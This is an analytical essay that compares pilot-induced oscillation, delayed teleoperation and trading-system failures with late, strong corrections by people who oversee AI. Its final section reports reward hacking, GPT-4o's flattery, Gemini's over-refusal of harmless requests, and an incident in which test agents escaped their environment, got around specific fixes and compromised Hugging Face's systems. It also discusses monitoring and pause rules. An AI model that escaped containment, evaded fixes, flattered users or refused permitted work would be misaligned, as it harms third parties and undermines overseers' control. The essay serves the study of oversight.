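The suppression filters reduced responsiveness, and this drawback was clearest on the sluggish aircraft, whose nose was slow to start moving because its commands passed through a smoothing filter. None of the suppression filters helped this aircraft much, and Bailey and Smith thought the loss of control authority probably outweighed any benefit. The filters did little harm on the aircraft without added delay, which was rated between 2 and 4 with them.

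*NASA's Flying Qualities Research Contributions to MIL-STD-1797C* (Mitchell, Klyde and colleagues, 2020) reviews three NASA flight programmes on such filters. The evaluators found that the filters can reduce PIOs caused by excessive delay, but considered them at best a temporary measure until engineers could improve the control system. The flights tested only plain delay, without rate limiting.

### Reversing a surface at its limit

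Ralph A'Harrah, an engineer at the Naval Air Development Center and later at NASA, proposed a way to remove the lag that rate limiting adds. In his scheme, a control surface moving at its maximum rate reverses as soon as the stick does, instead of continuing in the same direction until the returning command matches its position.

Reversing the surface as soon as the pilot reverses the stick creates an offset between them. Suppose a quick pull commands 20 degrees of surface movement, but the surface has moved only 10 when the pilot reverses. If the pilot then returns the stick to neutral slowly enough for the surface to follow, the surface moves back 20 degrees and ends up 10 degrees past neutral. The computers have to remove that error gradually, which means moving the surface without a command from the pilot.

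In March 1993, pilots tested the scheme for about three hours in a Learjet that could imitate other aircraft. In precise landings from an offset approach, it improved poor, PIO-prone handling to Level 2, with no tendency to oscillate. In a larger Air Force programme using the NT-33, the scheme reduced the tendency to oscillate, but removing the offset made the aircraft's roll less predictable, and handling was worst in aggressive tracking tasks well above the ground.

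A third set of flights, also limited to landings in the Learjet, mostly repeated the favourable result. Pilots still noted that the aircraft responded less to abrupt control movements, was less predictable and was out of trim. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the scheme works for small, precise corrections but not for large ones. This is a serious limitation, because a pilot in a severe PIO makes large control movements. Their recommendations for the next version of the military standard list devices against rate-limited PIO as a topic for discussion and propose no new requirement.

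### Telling the pilot that the surface is behind

A fly-by-wire stick does not usually let the pilot feel when a control surface has reached its rate limit, so Klyde and his colleagues developed two remedies. Both use the difference between the surface's actual position and where it would be without the rate limit. The Smart-Cue turns that difference into a force on the stick, so the pilot feels resistance as the surface falls behind. The Smart-Gain uses it to reduce the size of the command instead.

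A smaller command helps because it reduces the lag. In the earlier example of an actuator limited to 40 degrees per second, halving the command from 30 degrees either side to 15 cuts the lag from 65 degrees to 33. The surface still moves just as far, so the pilot loses no control at that moment, and the response comes sooner.

A force leaves the decision to the pilot, who may have a good reason for a large movement. But a frightened pilot can overpower it, and then only the Smart-Gain reduces the command. Klyde argues for having both. Pilots evaluated them in the Learjet on landings that began with a sideways correction, with the cues acting on roll. These flights tested only roll and only one task, so they do not show how well the cues work against the pitch oscillations that have caused most of the severe accidents. Klyde also reports flights with a related system, the SAFE-Cue, for aircraft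 whose control systems retune themselves after damage.

### Training

Training is the only remedy that needs no change to the aircraft. The committee wanted test pilots and engineers to experience a PIO in an in-flight simulator, and members who had done so strongly supported the idea. It thought ground simulators might be enough for the simpler, linear PIOs but would make less of an impression. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration had no such training.

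Evidence that training prevents PIOs is hard to find, because training is usually combined with other changes. For example, Mitchell and colleagues know of no published report of a pitch PIO during a shuttle landing after NASA installed the filter, but they note that shuttle pilots practised hundreds of landings before each mission. NASA had also made the stick heavier and the landing task easier, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the practice contributed.

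## Human correction of remote manipulators and automated trading

In the flight cases, the harmful delays were tenths of a second. An operator on Earth controlling a robot arm in space waits seconds to see each movement, and people supervising trading software may not intervene until it goes wrong. If late, strong corrections can destabilise any feedback loop, we should see this in both settings.

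In a PIO-like failure, the person's correction is late or its gain is too high. A PIO usually involves both. The correction was late if it would have worked had it taken effect at once, and the gain was too high if a smaller or slower version would have worked. Two other kinds of failure can look similar. In one, neither change would have helped because the person had misjudged what was wrong. In the other, a runaway, nobody corrects the process while it goes wrong.

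### Moving, then waiting

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes one of the first experiments on remote control with a delay. Participants moved a controller by hand, and a mechanical hand copied the movement after 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Their task was to reach and grip a small block with the mechanical hand, which they could see clearly, though they could not see the controller clearly.

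In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) extended the work to simple and complex tasks. Without being told to, most operators moved, stopped until they could see the result, and then moved again. The movements were open-loop, like a pilot's practised roll into a turn.

Stopping keeps control stable because each new movement responds to an error that is no longer changing. Suppose the hand is 100 millimetres from the block and every movement misses by 10 percent of the distance attempted. The error falls to 10 millimetres after the first movement and to 1 after the second. It would grow only if the operator moved more than twice as far as necessary. The length of the delay does not affect this condition, so an operator who waits can tolerate a delay of any length. What the delay costs is time, and Ferrell could accurately predict the total from measurements made without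 delay. Roughly,

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

The researchers set the reaction time at 0.2 seconds. The table applies this rule to an invented task that takes 4 seconds without delay and needs three waits. It also gives the crossover model's limit for someone who corrects continuously.

| Delay | Time when moving and waiting | Highest stable crossover frequency when correcting continuously |
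|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.0 s | 7.9 rad/s |
| 1.0 s | 7.6 s | 1.3 rad/s |
| 2.1 s | 10.9 s | 0.7 rad/s |
| 3.2 s | 14.2 s | 0.5 rad/s |

Moving and then waiting to see the result can also be faster than correcting continuously. With a 3.2-second delay, an operator who corrects continuously and gently enough to avoid overshoot needs about 18 seconds to remove 95 percent of an error, according to the crossover model. An operator who makes two one-second movements, each 10 percent off, and waits to see the result of each removes 99 percent in about 9 seconds. Continuous correction makes no use of people's ability to make fairly accurate movements without watching them.

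The rule implies that delay slows precise positioning most, because the operator has to make more corrections and wait after each one. The delays that Sheridan and Ferrell tested include the roughly 2.6 seconds a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. Operators on Earth faced this problem in the 1960s when they controlled the Surveyor landers.

People adopt the move-and-wait strategy so naturally that experimenters sometimes have to prevent it. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, participants steered a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in early trials, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a pace. The study therefore measured how well people perform when they cannot wait. A surgeon who is free to pause might do better, but the operation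 would take longer. In other experiments by Ferrell and his co-workers, people who tried to move continuously could not coordinate hand and eye with a delay of only 0.3 seconds.

### When the operator cannot wait

An operator tracking a moving target can't stop and wait out the delay. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, a report for NASA, Adams (1961) had people track a target whose motion combined four sine waves, the fastest at 16 cycles per minute (about 1.7 radians per second). According to the crossover model, people can correct errors at that frequency only if the total delay is less than 0.9 seconds. But this was a pursuit task, so people could learn the target's rhythm and send commands early. Such anticipation can mask the effects of a long delay as long as the target moves predictably.

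A remote driver can see the road ahead and steer early to compensate for delay. If the link and the driver together add half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres before the wheels respond to what the camera records. Steering early helps with a bend but not with a skid or a sudden gust.

The driver's best remedy is to slow down, which shortens that distance and also lowers the gain. At half the speed, the same turn of the steering wheel produces a quarter of the sideways acceleration, as long as the tyres grip. France's civil aviation authority relied on a similar effect when it told Falcon crews to slow down after a pitch-feel failure. A car can also stop, unlike an aircraft, so its driver can move and wait.

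When a pilot flies a drone through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, each command takes 0.24 seconds to reach the drone, and the picture takes as long to return. Distance alone therefore adds 0.48 seconds, more than three times the delay that worsened the NT-33's rating from about 2 to 9. If the pilot and aircraft contribute another 0.3 seconds, the highest stable crossover frequency falls from 5.2 to 2.0 radians per second. That may be enough to hold a height in smooth air, but it is poorly suited to landing by hand in gusts. The US Air Force has commonly had a second crew near the runway take off and land its large drones over a direct radio link.

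Engineers have found other ways to reduce the delay the operator has to work with. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews thirty years of this work. A predictive display immediately shows where a model predicts the arm will go, so the operator corrects against the prediction instead of the delayed picture. This helps only while the model is right. If the arm is moving a block and the block slips, for example, the operator does not find out until the real picture arrives.

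Under supervisory control, the operator sends a goal, such as "grip the block", and a computer at the far end makes the small corrections. This reduces the number of waits in Ferrell's rule. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, ten waits take 34 seconds and two take 7. The computer can also do things a distant person cannot, such as letting the arm yield on contact or tightening the grip before an object falls. However, the operator is then mostly watching, which creates the problem that pilots have with autopilots.

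### Taking over from an autopilot

A pilot who has been flying by hand knows from recent stick movements how the aircraft is responding. The National Research Council committee describes a deliberate way to learn this, called stick pumping, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth to feel out the aircraft's response. A pilot who has only been watching takes over without this recent experience.

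The pilot may also take over when the error is already large. An autopilot often disconnects when it can no longer hold the aircraft, leaving an error that would never have built up in careful manual flying. Even with normal gain, a large error produces a large command. In the earlier example of a rate-limited actuator, raising the command from 5 degrees to 30 increased the delay from 0.05 seconds to 0.23. A pilot whose gain stayed the same would give the smaller command for a two-degree error and the larger one for a twelve-degree error, so the larger error would bring several times the delay.

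Two well-known accidents in 1994 did not follow this pattern, in which a takeover leads to over-control. On 31 October, an ATR 72 airliner was flying on autopilot in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana. Ice formed a ridge on the wing behind the inflatable strips meant to break it off. The ridge changed the airflow over the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, so that the air itself pushed them over. The autopilot disconnected, and the ailerons moved almost to their limit in about a quarter of a second. The crew briefly reduced the bank, but the aircraft rolled away again, and all 68 people on board died.

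A faster reaction might have helped a little at Roselawn, but the trouble had built up as a runaway while the autopilot was flying, and nobody had made a correction that could have prevented it. The crew then faced forces they had no reason to expect, but there was no cycle in which each late correction led to the next.

On 26 April, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected go-around mode, which commands a climb. The crew wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward. The autopilot, engaged in go-around mode, responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a tail surface larger than the elevators the column controls, further in the nose-up direction. By the time the crew gave up on landing, the stabiliser was close to its limit. Full engine thrust raised the nose further, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

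The push on the column was wrong because the autopilot was working against it. It was neither late nor too strong for a pilot who wants to descend, and a gentler push would only have prolonged the conflict. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and needed to disconnect the autopilot and reset the stabiliser. The Falcon crew of 1999 had the reverse problem: pulling on their column disconnected an autopilot that they may have expected to stay on.

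Both accidents resemble the non-oscillatory events that the committee puts in Category III. The committee had found only a few such events, and they had little in common. Its warning that sudden takeovers raise the risk of PIO is still reasonable, but a crew can take over badly without being caught in an oscillation.

### Knight Capital: removing the code that worked

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes. Staff reportedly made things worse by removing new software from the servers where it worked. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

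The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had installed new code on its servers over several days for a trading programme that started that morning, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function.

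When orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, the server kept sending out smaller orders. The system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million.

The SEC order confirms that staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it while the system was still connected to the market. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers as well, which in the SEC's words "worsened the problem". The SEC does not give the time of this change or its share of the loss, so the record does not support any figure for what it cost Knight. If the system spread orders evenly, the change could have raised the rate of unwanted trading up to eightfold, but the actual increase is unknown.

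Removing the new code a minute after the market opened, or from only two or three servers, would have been just as wrong, because the staff had misdiagnosed the problem. Their mistake was understandable, since the new code was what had changed that day and engineers commonly undo the latest change when something breaks. Morgenfeld reasoned the same way when he came out of afterburner in the YF-22.

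Knight's staff also had poor information. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, which made the position's origin hard to identify. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged during heavy trading. Staff therefore saw the position late and inaccurately, as a pilot might with a slow instrument, but even with perfect information about the position, they could not have told which code was at fault.

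Knight's staff did not need to know that to stop the losses from growing. The account had a limit of $2 million, which the system would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The SEC also found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting is like letting go of the stick, except that an aircraft that is stable on its own returns to steady flight, while Knight would still have held whatever shares it had bought by then.

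An earlier mistake had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices to the market. Knight added safeguards only to that system, and the SEC criticised it for not considering whether other systems could also send faulty orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

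The second market case is the "flash crash", in which US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and the blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted most of the summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price.

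Markets were already nervous about European debt that afternoon, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, done partly by hand and with attention to price and time, the fund had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The case began with excess gain in the sense that the fund made the same correction to its risk about fifteen times faster than before. Judging by the earlier sale, a slower correction would probably have done less harm.

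Tying the sales to trading volume also created a loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them on to reduce their own holdings. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to k further trades in the next minute, its own sales would keep growing when

0.09 · (1 + k) > 1

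or when k is above about 10. Nobody has published a value for k, but contracts were certainly changing hands many times over. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The traders who shed their holdings were making corrections that fed the fall, which is like a PIO in one way. Yet all the selling pushed in the same direction, and the price did not swing back and forth as the nose of an aircraft does. As a whole, the fall was a runaway, because nothing in the program responded to the price.

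At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price had fallen 1.7 percent in the previous 15 seconds, to the day's low. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, as the popular account says.

It is harder to show that the pause caused the recovery. SEC and CFTC (2010) slides from a joint meeting that May dated the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, claimed that the pause led to the rally, but it had an interest in saying so. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. But we can't observe what would have happened without the pause, and such a safeguard is triggered when a fall is at its steepest,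 so some recovery is likely to follow it in any case.

The selling program is better evidence. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and kept running until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. It must therefore have sold the remaining 40,000 in under six minutes, at more than twice the earlier average rate. Since the fund did not slow its selling, the recovery must have come from returning buyers. That fits the idea that the pause gave people and machines time to place orders, though prices more than 5 percent lower would have attracted buyers too.

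Meanwhile, a different kind of pause was harming the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges might cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew from the market. Sellers kept selling, and for some stocks the only remaining offers to buy were automatic placeholders at a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent above or below earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

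The futures exchange halted buying and selling at the same time, so the price could not fall further while people decided what to do. When a firm paused on its own, the market lost a buyer but the sellers remained. Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses reduced the market's capacity to absorb sales when it was needed.

The stock market took about a quarter of an hour to settle, as staff verified their data and resumed trading. The five-second pause was long for a computer but short for a person checking whether the data were right. According to FOW's trade-press report *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on the day but might be too short if big news were driving the market. Operators of remote manipulators had an easier choice, because they knew how long the delay was and could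 see when the arm had stopped.

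## What the evidence implies for people who oversee AI systems

AI developers rarely have a direct measure of what people want, so they train a system on a stand-in, often a score from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. As the system gets better at earning a high score, it may find ways to earn it that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Pilot-induced oscillation suggests a difficulty with the common reply that the measure doesn't have to be perfect because people can watch what the system does and keep correcting the measure. Corrections that are sensible one at a time can make things worse if they are late and strong.

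### When correcting the measure works

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models both the problem and a response to it mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the machine's goal. Because resources are limited, the machine improves the listed attributes at the expense of the others. Under fairly general conditions, a machine that pursues any fixed, incomplete goal for long enough leaves the person worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse.

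One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the goal. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

In the model, people can avoid the fall by updating the goal at regular intervals or switching the machine off. This guarantee has two main conditions. First, the machine must not waste resources, so whatever it takes from one attribute has to go into another. Without that condition, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Second, the machine must change the world only a little between updates. If it changes things at a rate of at most ε and people step in every δ, then ε·δ must be small enough that the current goal is still a good one. This product is a rate multiplied by a time, much like the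 w·T that limits a pilot in the crossover model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people see the current state of the world. An invented example shows what happens to the website if they see an old state instead. Suppose it starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that the squares of the four amounts must add up to 100. The total is 16, and the best possible is 20, with 5 of each. The designers always put the two scarcest attributes in the goal, as the theory recommends. With current information, they would stop at 5 of each, but with old information they let the system overshoot that point, swap the goal, let it overshoot again on the way back, and so on.

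Suppose also that the system moves at a steady pace and would take four and a half weeks to go from the balanced state to one with no diversity or well-being. In each swing, the total then falls to 19.7 if the information is one week old and to 17.3 if it is three weeks old. If the information is more than about 3.7 weeks old, the lowest total in each swing is below the website's starting total. The swings stay the same size, and a full cycle takes four times the delay, as it does for a pilot at the limit of stability.

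Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated correction in a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a model of people's preferences. They ran the process four times, each time collecting new comparisons between the latest AI model's answers and retraining the preference model on them. A much larger preference model stood in for the people, so the researchers could see how far the smaller model's scores had drifted from the "true" preferences.

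When training took the model far from its starting point, true scores became negative with one round but stayed positive with four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation of the score remained in every design the researchers tried. The most reliable design kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted from the original model each round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

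This supports the reply, but the conditions were easy. The language model was tiny by current standards, with about 410 million parameters, and the comparisons were always of its latest version, so there was no delay. The remaining failures also involved not recovering from an early error, rather than swinging from one error to its opposite.

### The objection in steps

Applied to AI, the argument from pilot-induced oscillation goes as follows:

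1. A system finds a way to score well without doing what people want. People are slow to notice because the score looks good.
2. By the time they notice, the behaviour is widespread or has become a public embarrassment, so they respond with a strong fix.
3. The system has gone on changing in the meantime, so the fix acts on behaviour that is no longer the same.
4. The fix causes a new error, perhaps the opposite one, which people again notice late.

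The fourth step makes this an oscillation. If a fix is late but works, or misses, the system has a different problem.

Several papers argue for parts of this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a problem and intervene while this can still change the outcome. It argues that formal authority can outlast practical control if a system changes faster than people can understand it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the largest effects of a regulation may appear long after it is introduced, when companies have already adapted to it. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment needs formal control theory, partly because human oversight is a bottleneck.

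The closest published link between pilot-induced oscillation and AI oversight seems to be a NASA paper by Zahn, Patterson and colleagues on "automation-induced oscillations" in aircraft. They describe these as interactions in wind between the pilot, the software engineer and the vehicle, including its latency. Counting the engineer makes the comparison with AI oversight closer, because an engineer also corrects the aircraft's behaviour, by changing its software between flights. The paper reports flight tests of aircraft, but no published study appears to have tested whether people who oversee an AI system fall into a similar oscillation, so the argument rests on theory and analogy.

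### A worked illustration

The simplest version of the argument has one error and one group of overseers. Let x be how far a system's behaviour is from what people want in a given round of updates, positive if it is too permissive and negative if it is too cautious. In each round, the overseers remove a fraction k of the error they can see, but their data are d rounds old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

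The numbers below illustrate the mathematics and do not come from any real system.

| Age of the data | The error settles if k is below | Length of the cycle at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| current (d = 0) | 2 | 2 rounds |
| one round old (d = 1) | 1 | 6 rounds |
| two rounds old (d = 2) | 0.62 | 10 rounds |
| five rounds old (d = 5) | 0.28 | 22 rounds |

To find these limits, suppose that the error cycles for ever at a constant size, advancing by an angle θ in each round. The change from one round to the next is then 2·sin(θ/2) times the size of the swing, and this has to equal k. The change also has to be exactly opposite to the error d rounds earlier, which happens when θ is 90 degrees divided by d + ½. Together these give

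k < 2·sin( 90° / (2d + 1) )

When the data is old, this is almost the same as requiring k·(d + ½) to be below π/2, which is again the crossover model's limit. The extra half round is there because each correction stays in force for a whole round.

Someone who sees an error of 10 and wants to remove it would naturally choose full correction (k = 1). The next table starts from an error that has been 10 for some time.

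| Round | Current data, k = 1 | One round old, k = 1 | One round old, k = 0.5 | Two rounds old, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −2.5 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −1.3 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 30 |

If overseers correct the full error each round using data one round old, they remove the error and then remove it again, because they are still looking at the old value. This cycle never ends. With data two rounds old, the same policy makes each swing larger. Halving the correction fixes the one-round case. So does making a full correction and then waiting for fresh data before making another, as operators of remote manipulators do.

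*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) contains a more hopeful result for a controller that adjusts a setting of its own after seeing each loss. If every loss becomes visible within D steps, the average loss after t steps stays below

target + (C/η + D + 1) / (t + 1)

where η is the size of each adjustment and C is a constant. A delay of 10 steps therefore adds at most 0.01 after a thousand steps. This does not contradict the table, because the guarantee covers the average. An error that swings evenly above and below its target has an acceptable average, but an overseer may care about the worst moment. The formula also shows the price of caution, since smaller adjustments make the C/η term larger and the guarantee slower to take hold.

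### Where the likeness holds

Delays add up for overseers as they do for pilots. Overseers need time to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. Reacting to an alarm within minutes helps little if the alarm comes weeks after the behaviour began.

The strength of a correction also matters. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, independent researcher Ziegler (2026) had a supervising program watch an AI agent search for a file. The supervisor could warn the agent or block an action that repeated a failed attempt. In some runs, Ziegler made the agent's tools fail when the supervisor tightened its control. The supervisor then treated the failure as the agent's mistake and blocked the retry that would have worked.

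| Supervisor of a simple scripted agent that tends to repeat itself | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Tightening causes no failures | 88% |
| Tightening often causes failures | 19% |
| The same, but the supervisor backs off after failures it caused | 40% |
| The same, but the supervisor intervenes at random about as often as the one that backs off | 30% |

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the induced failures cut completion from 83 to 33 percent, and the best of three back-off settings raised it to 75 percent. Backing off did not help a second, scripted agent, which performed poorly without supervision. The experiment tests the strength of supervision, not its delay, and the agents got stuck instead of oscillating. Ziegler also chose how often tightening caused a failure and told the supervisor which failures it had caused, which real overseers seldom know. Still,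 the experiment clearly shows that an agent can perform worse with a supervisor than without one.

*Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) shows excess gain and excess lag in programs that control how fast an advertiser's budget is spent. A version that responded more strongly to errors repeatedly overspent, collapsed and resettled. Another version averaged recent spending before reacting, which delayed its corrections, and it performed worst, with an error 173 percent higher than that of the program in use. Smaller adjustments prevented the overshoot but took longer to reach the target. No person was in this loop, so the paper supports the general theory more than the claim about human overseers.

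Overseers can also reach a limit without noticing, as a pilot does when a control surface reaches its maximum speed. Suppose reviewers can check 100 pieces of work a day and AI agents produce 120. After 30 days, 600 pieces are waiting and the newest will wait six days for review. Reviewers still complete 100 reviews a day, so anyone watching only that figure would see nothing wrong.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this kind of pressure. People at these companies review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have reviewed it, and the volume forces them to choose between rubber-stamping the work and handing the review to more agents. Rubber-stamping keeps the queue short, but it means people no longer correct anything.

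When several people correct the same error at once, their corrections add up, as they would if a pilot and copilot both moved their sticks. Suppose two teams each remove 60 percent of an error, using data one round old. Either team alone would bring the error to rest, so neither would find a fault in its own work. Together they apply a correction of 1.2 times the error, which is above the limit of 1, and the swings grow.

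### Where it weakens

The most important difference between an overseer and a pilot favours the overseer, who usually acts in steps and can often wait or stop the system, while a pilot near the ground has to keep flying. Someone who waits to see the full effect of each fix avoids the cycles in the table, however long the delay. Competition may discourage waiting, but the feedback loop itself does not require haste.

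Waiting works only if the error does not grow. Suppose an uncorrected error grows by a factor of a each round. With data one round old, k must then be between a − 1 and 1. If the error grows by a fifth each round, any k between 0.2 and 1 works, but if it doubles, no value does. A pilot who releases the controls of a well-designed aircraft can expect it to settle, but an overseer cannot assume that every AI system will, especially one that copies its mistakes into other systems or its own training data.

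An AI system may also adapt to the correction itself. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) notes that in classical control, the mathematical model of the controlled system does not change in response to control signals. An aircraft meets this assumption fairly well because it does not learn from the pilot's corrections. A trained system may instead pursue the same goal in another way, so that an error corrected in one place reappears in another. This is displacement rather than oscillation, and correcting more gently would not prevent it.

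The overseer's judgement can change as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that training on the approval of tired or inattentive raters would reward systems for keeping oversight weak. It proposes auditing approval against independent measures of oversight quality. In the terms of the illustration, the overseers would be reading x from an instrument that the system can influence, and no choice of k corrects for that.

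Many AI errors also have no opposite error for a correction to overshoot into. If an agent breaks into a computer, for example, overcorrecting only makes its restrictions tighter than necessary. Overshoot is possible when a system is too cautious or too permissive, because correcting one can cause the other.

### Three records, and one overshoot

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini assistant began generating images of people, Google switched the feature off. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google had overcorrected, and a smaller or more selective correction would have worked better. But Google made the correction before release, to prevent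 known failings of image generators, and reported no series of late fixes in alternating directions, so in aviation terms this was a single excessive input rather than an oscillation.

The events of April 2025 fit the claim about stand-in measures more closely. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test results. It began restoring the previous version three days after release. Restoring a known version avoids the risk of overshoot because nobody has to guess how large a correction to make. This resembles restarting from the original model, which worked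 best for Wolf and colleagues.

The delay was much longer in the third record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates come from a technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| about 26 May | An internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission |
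| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff judged that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service and fixed specific weaknesses |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
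| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible and stopped the tests |

OpenAI recognised what was happening 55 days after the first signs and nine days after the attack began. Very little of that delay was reaction time. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to the test but underestimated what it meant. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, every laboratory should measure the time between a signal and an adequate assessment of it.

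The early corrections were also too weak. The first response was to let the test continue. The second closed particular weaknesses, and the agents got past that fix within about two days of the rebuild. A gentler response would not have helped, but a broader one in June might have. After 20 July the response was strong. OpenAI cut most of the test environment's connections, shut down all work with the model family involved by 23 July, and stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. There is no sign in the record that this caused a new error. So the case shows lateness and displacement, but not the excess gain that a PIO-like failure needs.

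Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) confirms the starting point of the objection. It reports that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Those rewards reinforced the behaviour that overseers later had to stop.

Three incidents cannot show how often overseers overshoot. Companies publish accounts of conspicuous failures, but they might never report a mild swing between too strict and too lax that is spread over several releases.

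### Shorter delays and smaller corrections

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, identify three ways people currently oversee AI agents: auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. Auditing has the longest delay, because the agent has already finished. Steering is the most like flying by hand, so it is the most exposed to the kind of oscillation pilots cause. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, which acts in advance or in real time. Setting a limit in advance is one way to avoid the oscillation, because the limit does not depend on anyone's reaction time.

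After July, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of what agents do and of their written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. If this works, a pause will come about an hour after the sign. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement about its own monitors after it knew what to look for.

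Pausing by default makes sense when waiting is dangerous, but it means every false alarm causes a needless pause. People also learn to discount alarms that are usually false, as the Falcon's crew seem to have done with their warning light. OpenAI's targets will therefore depend on how many false alarms the monitors produce.

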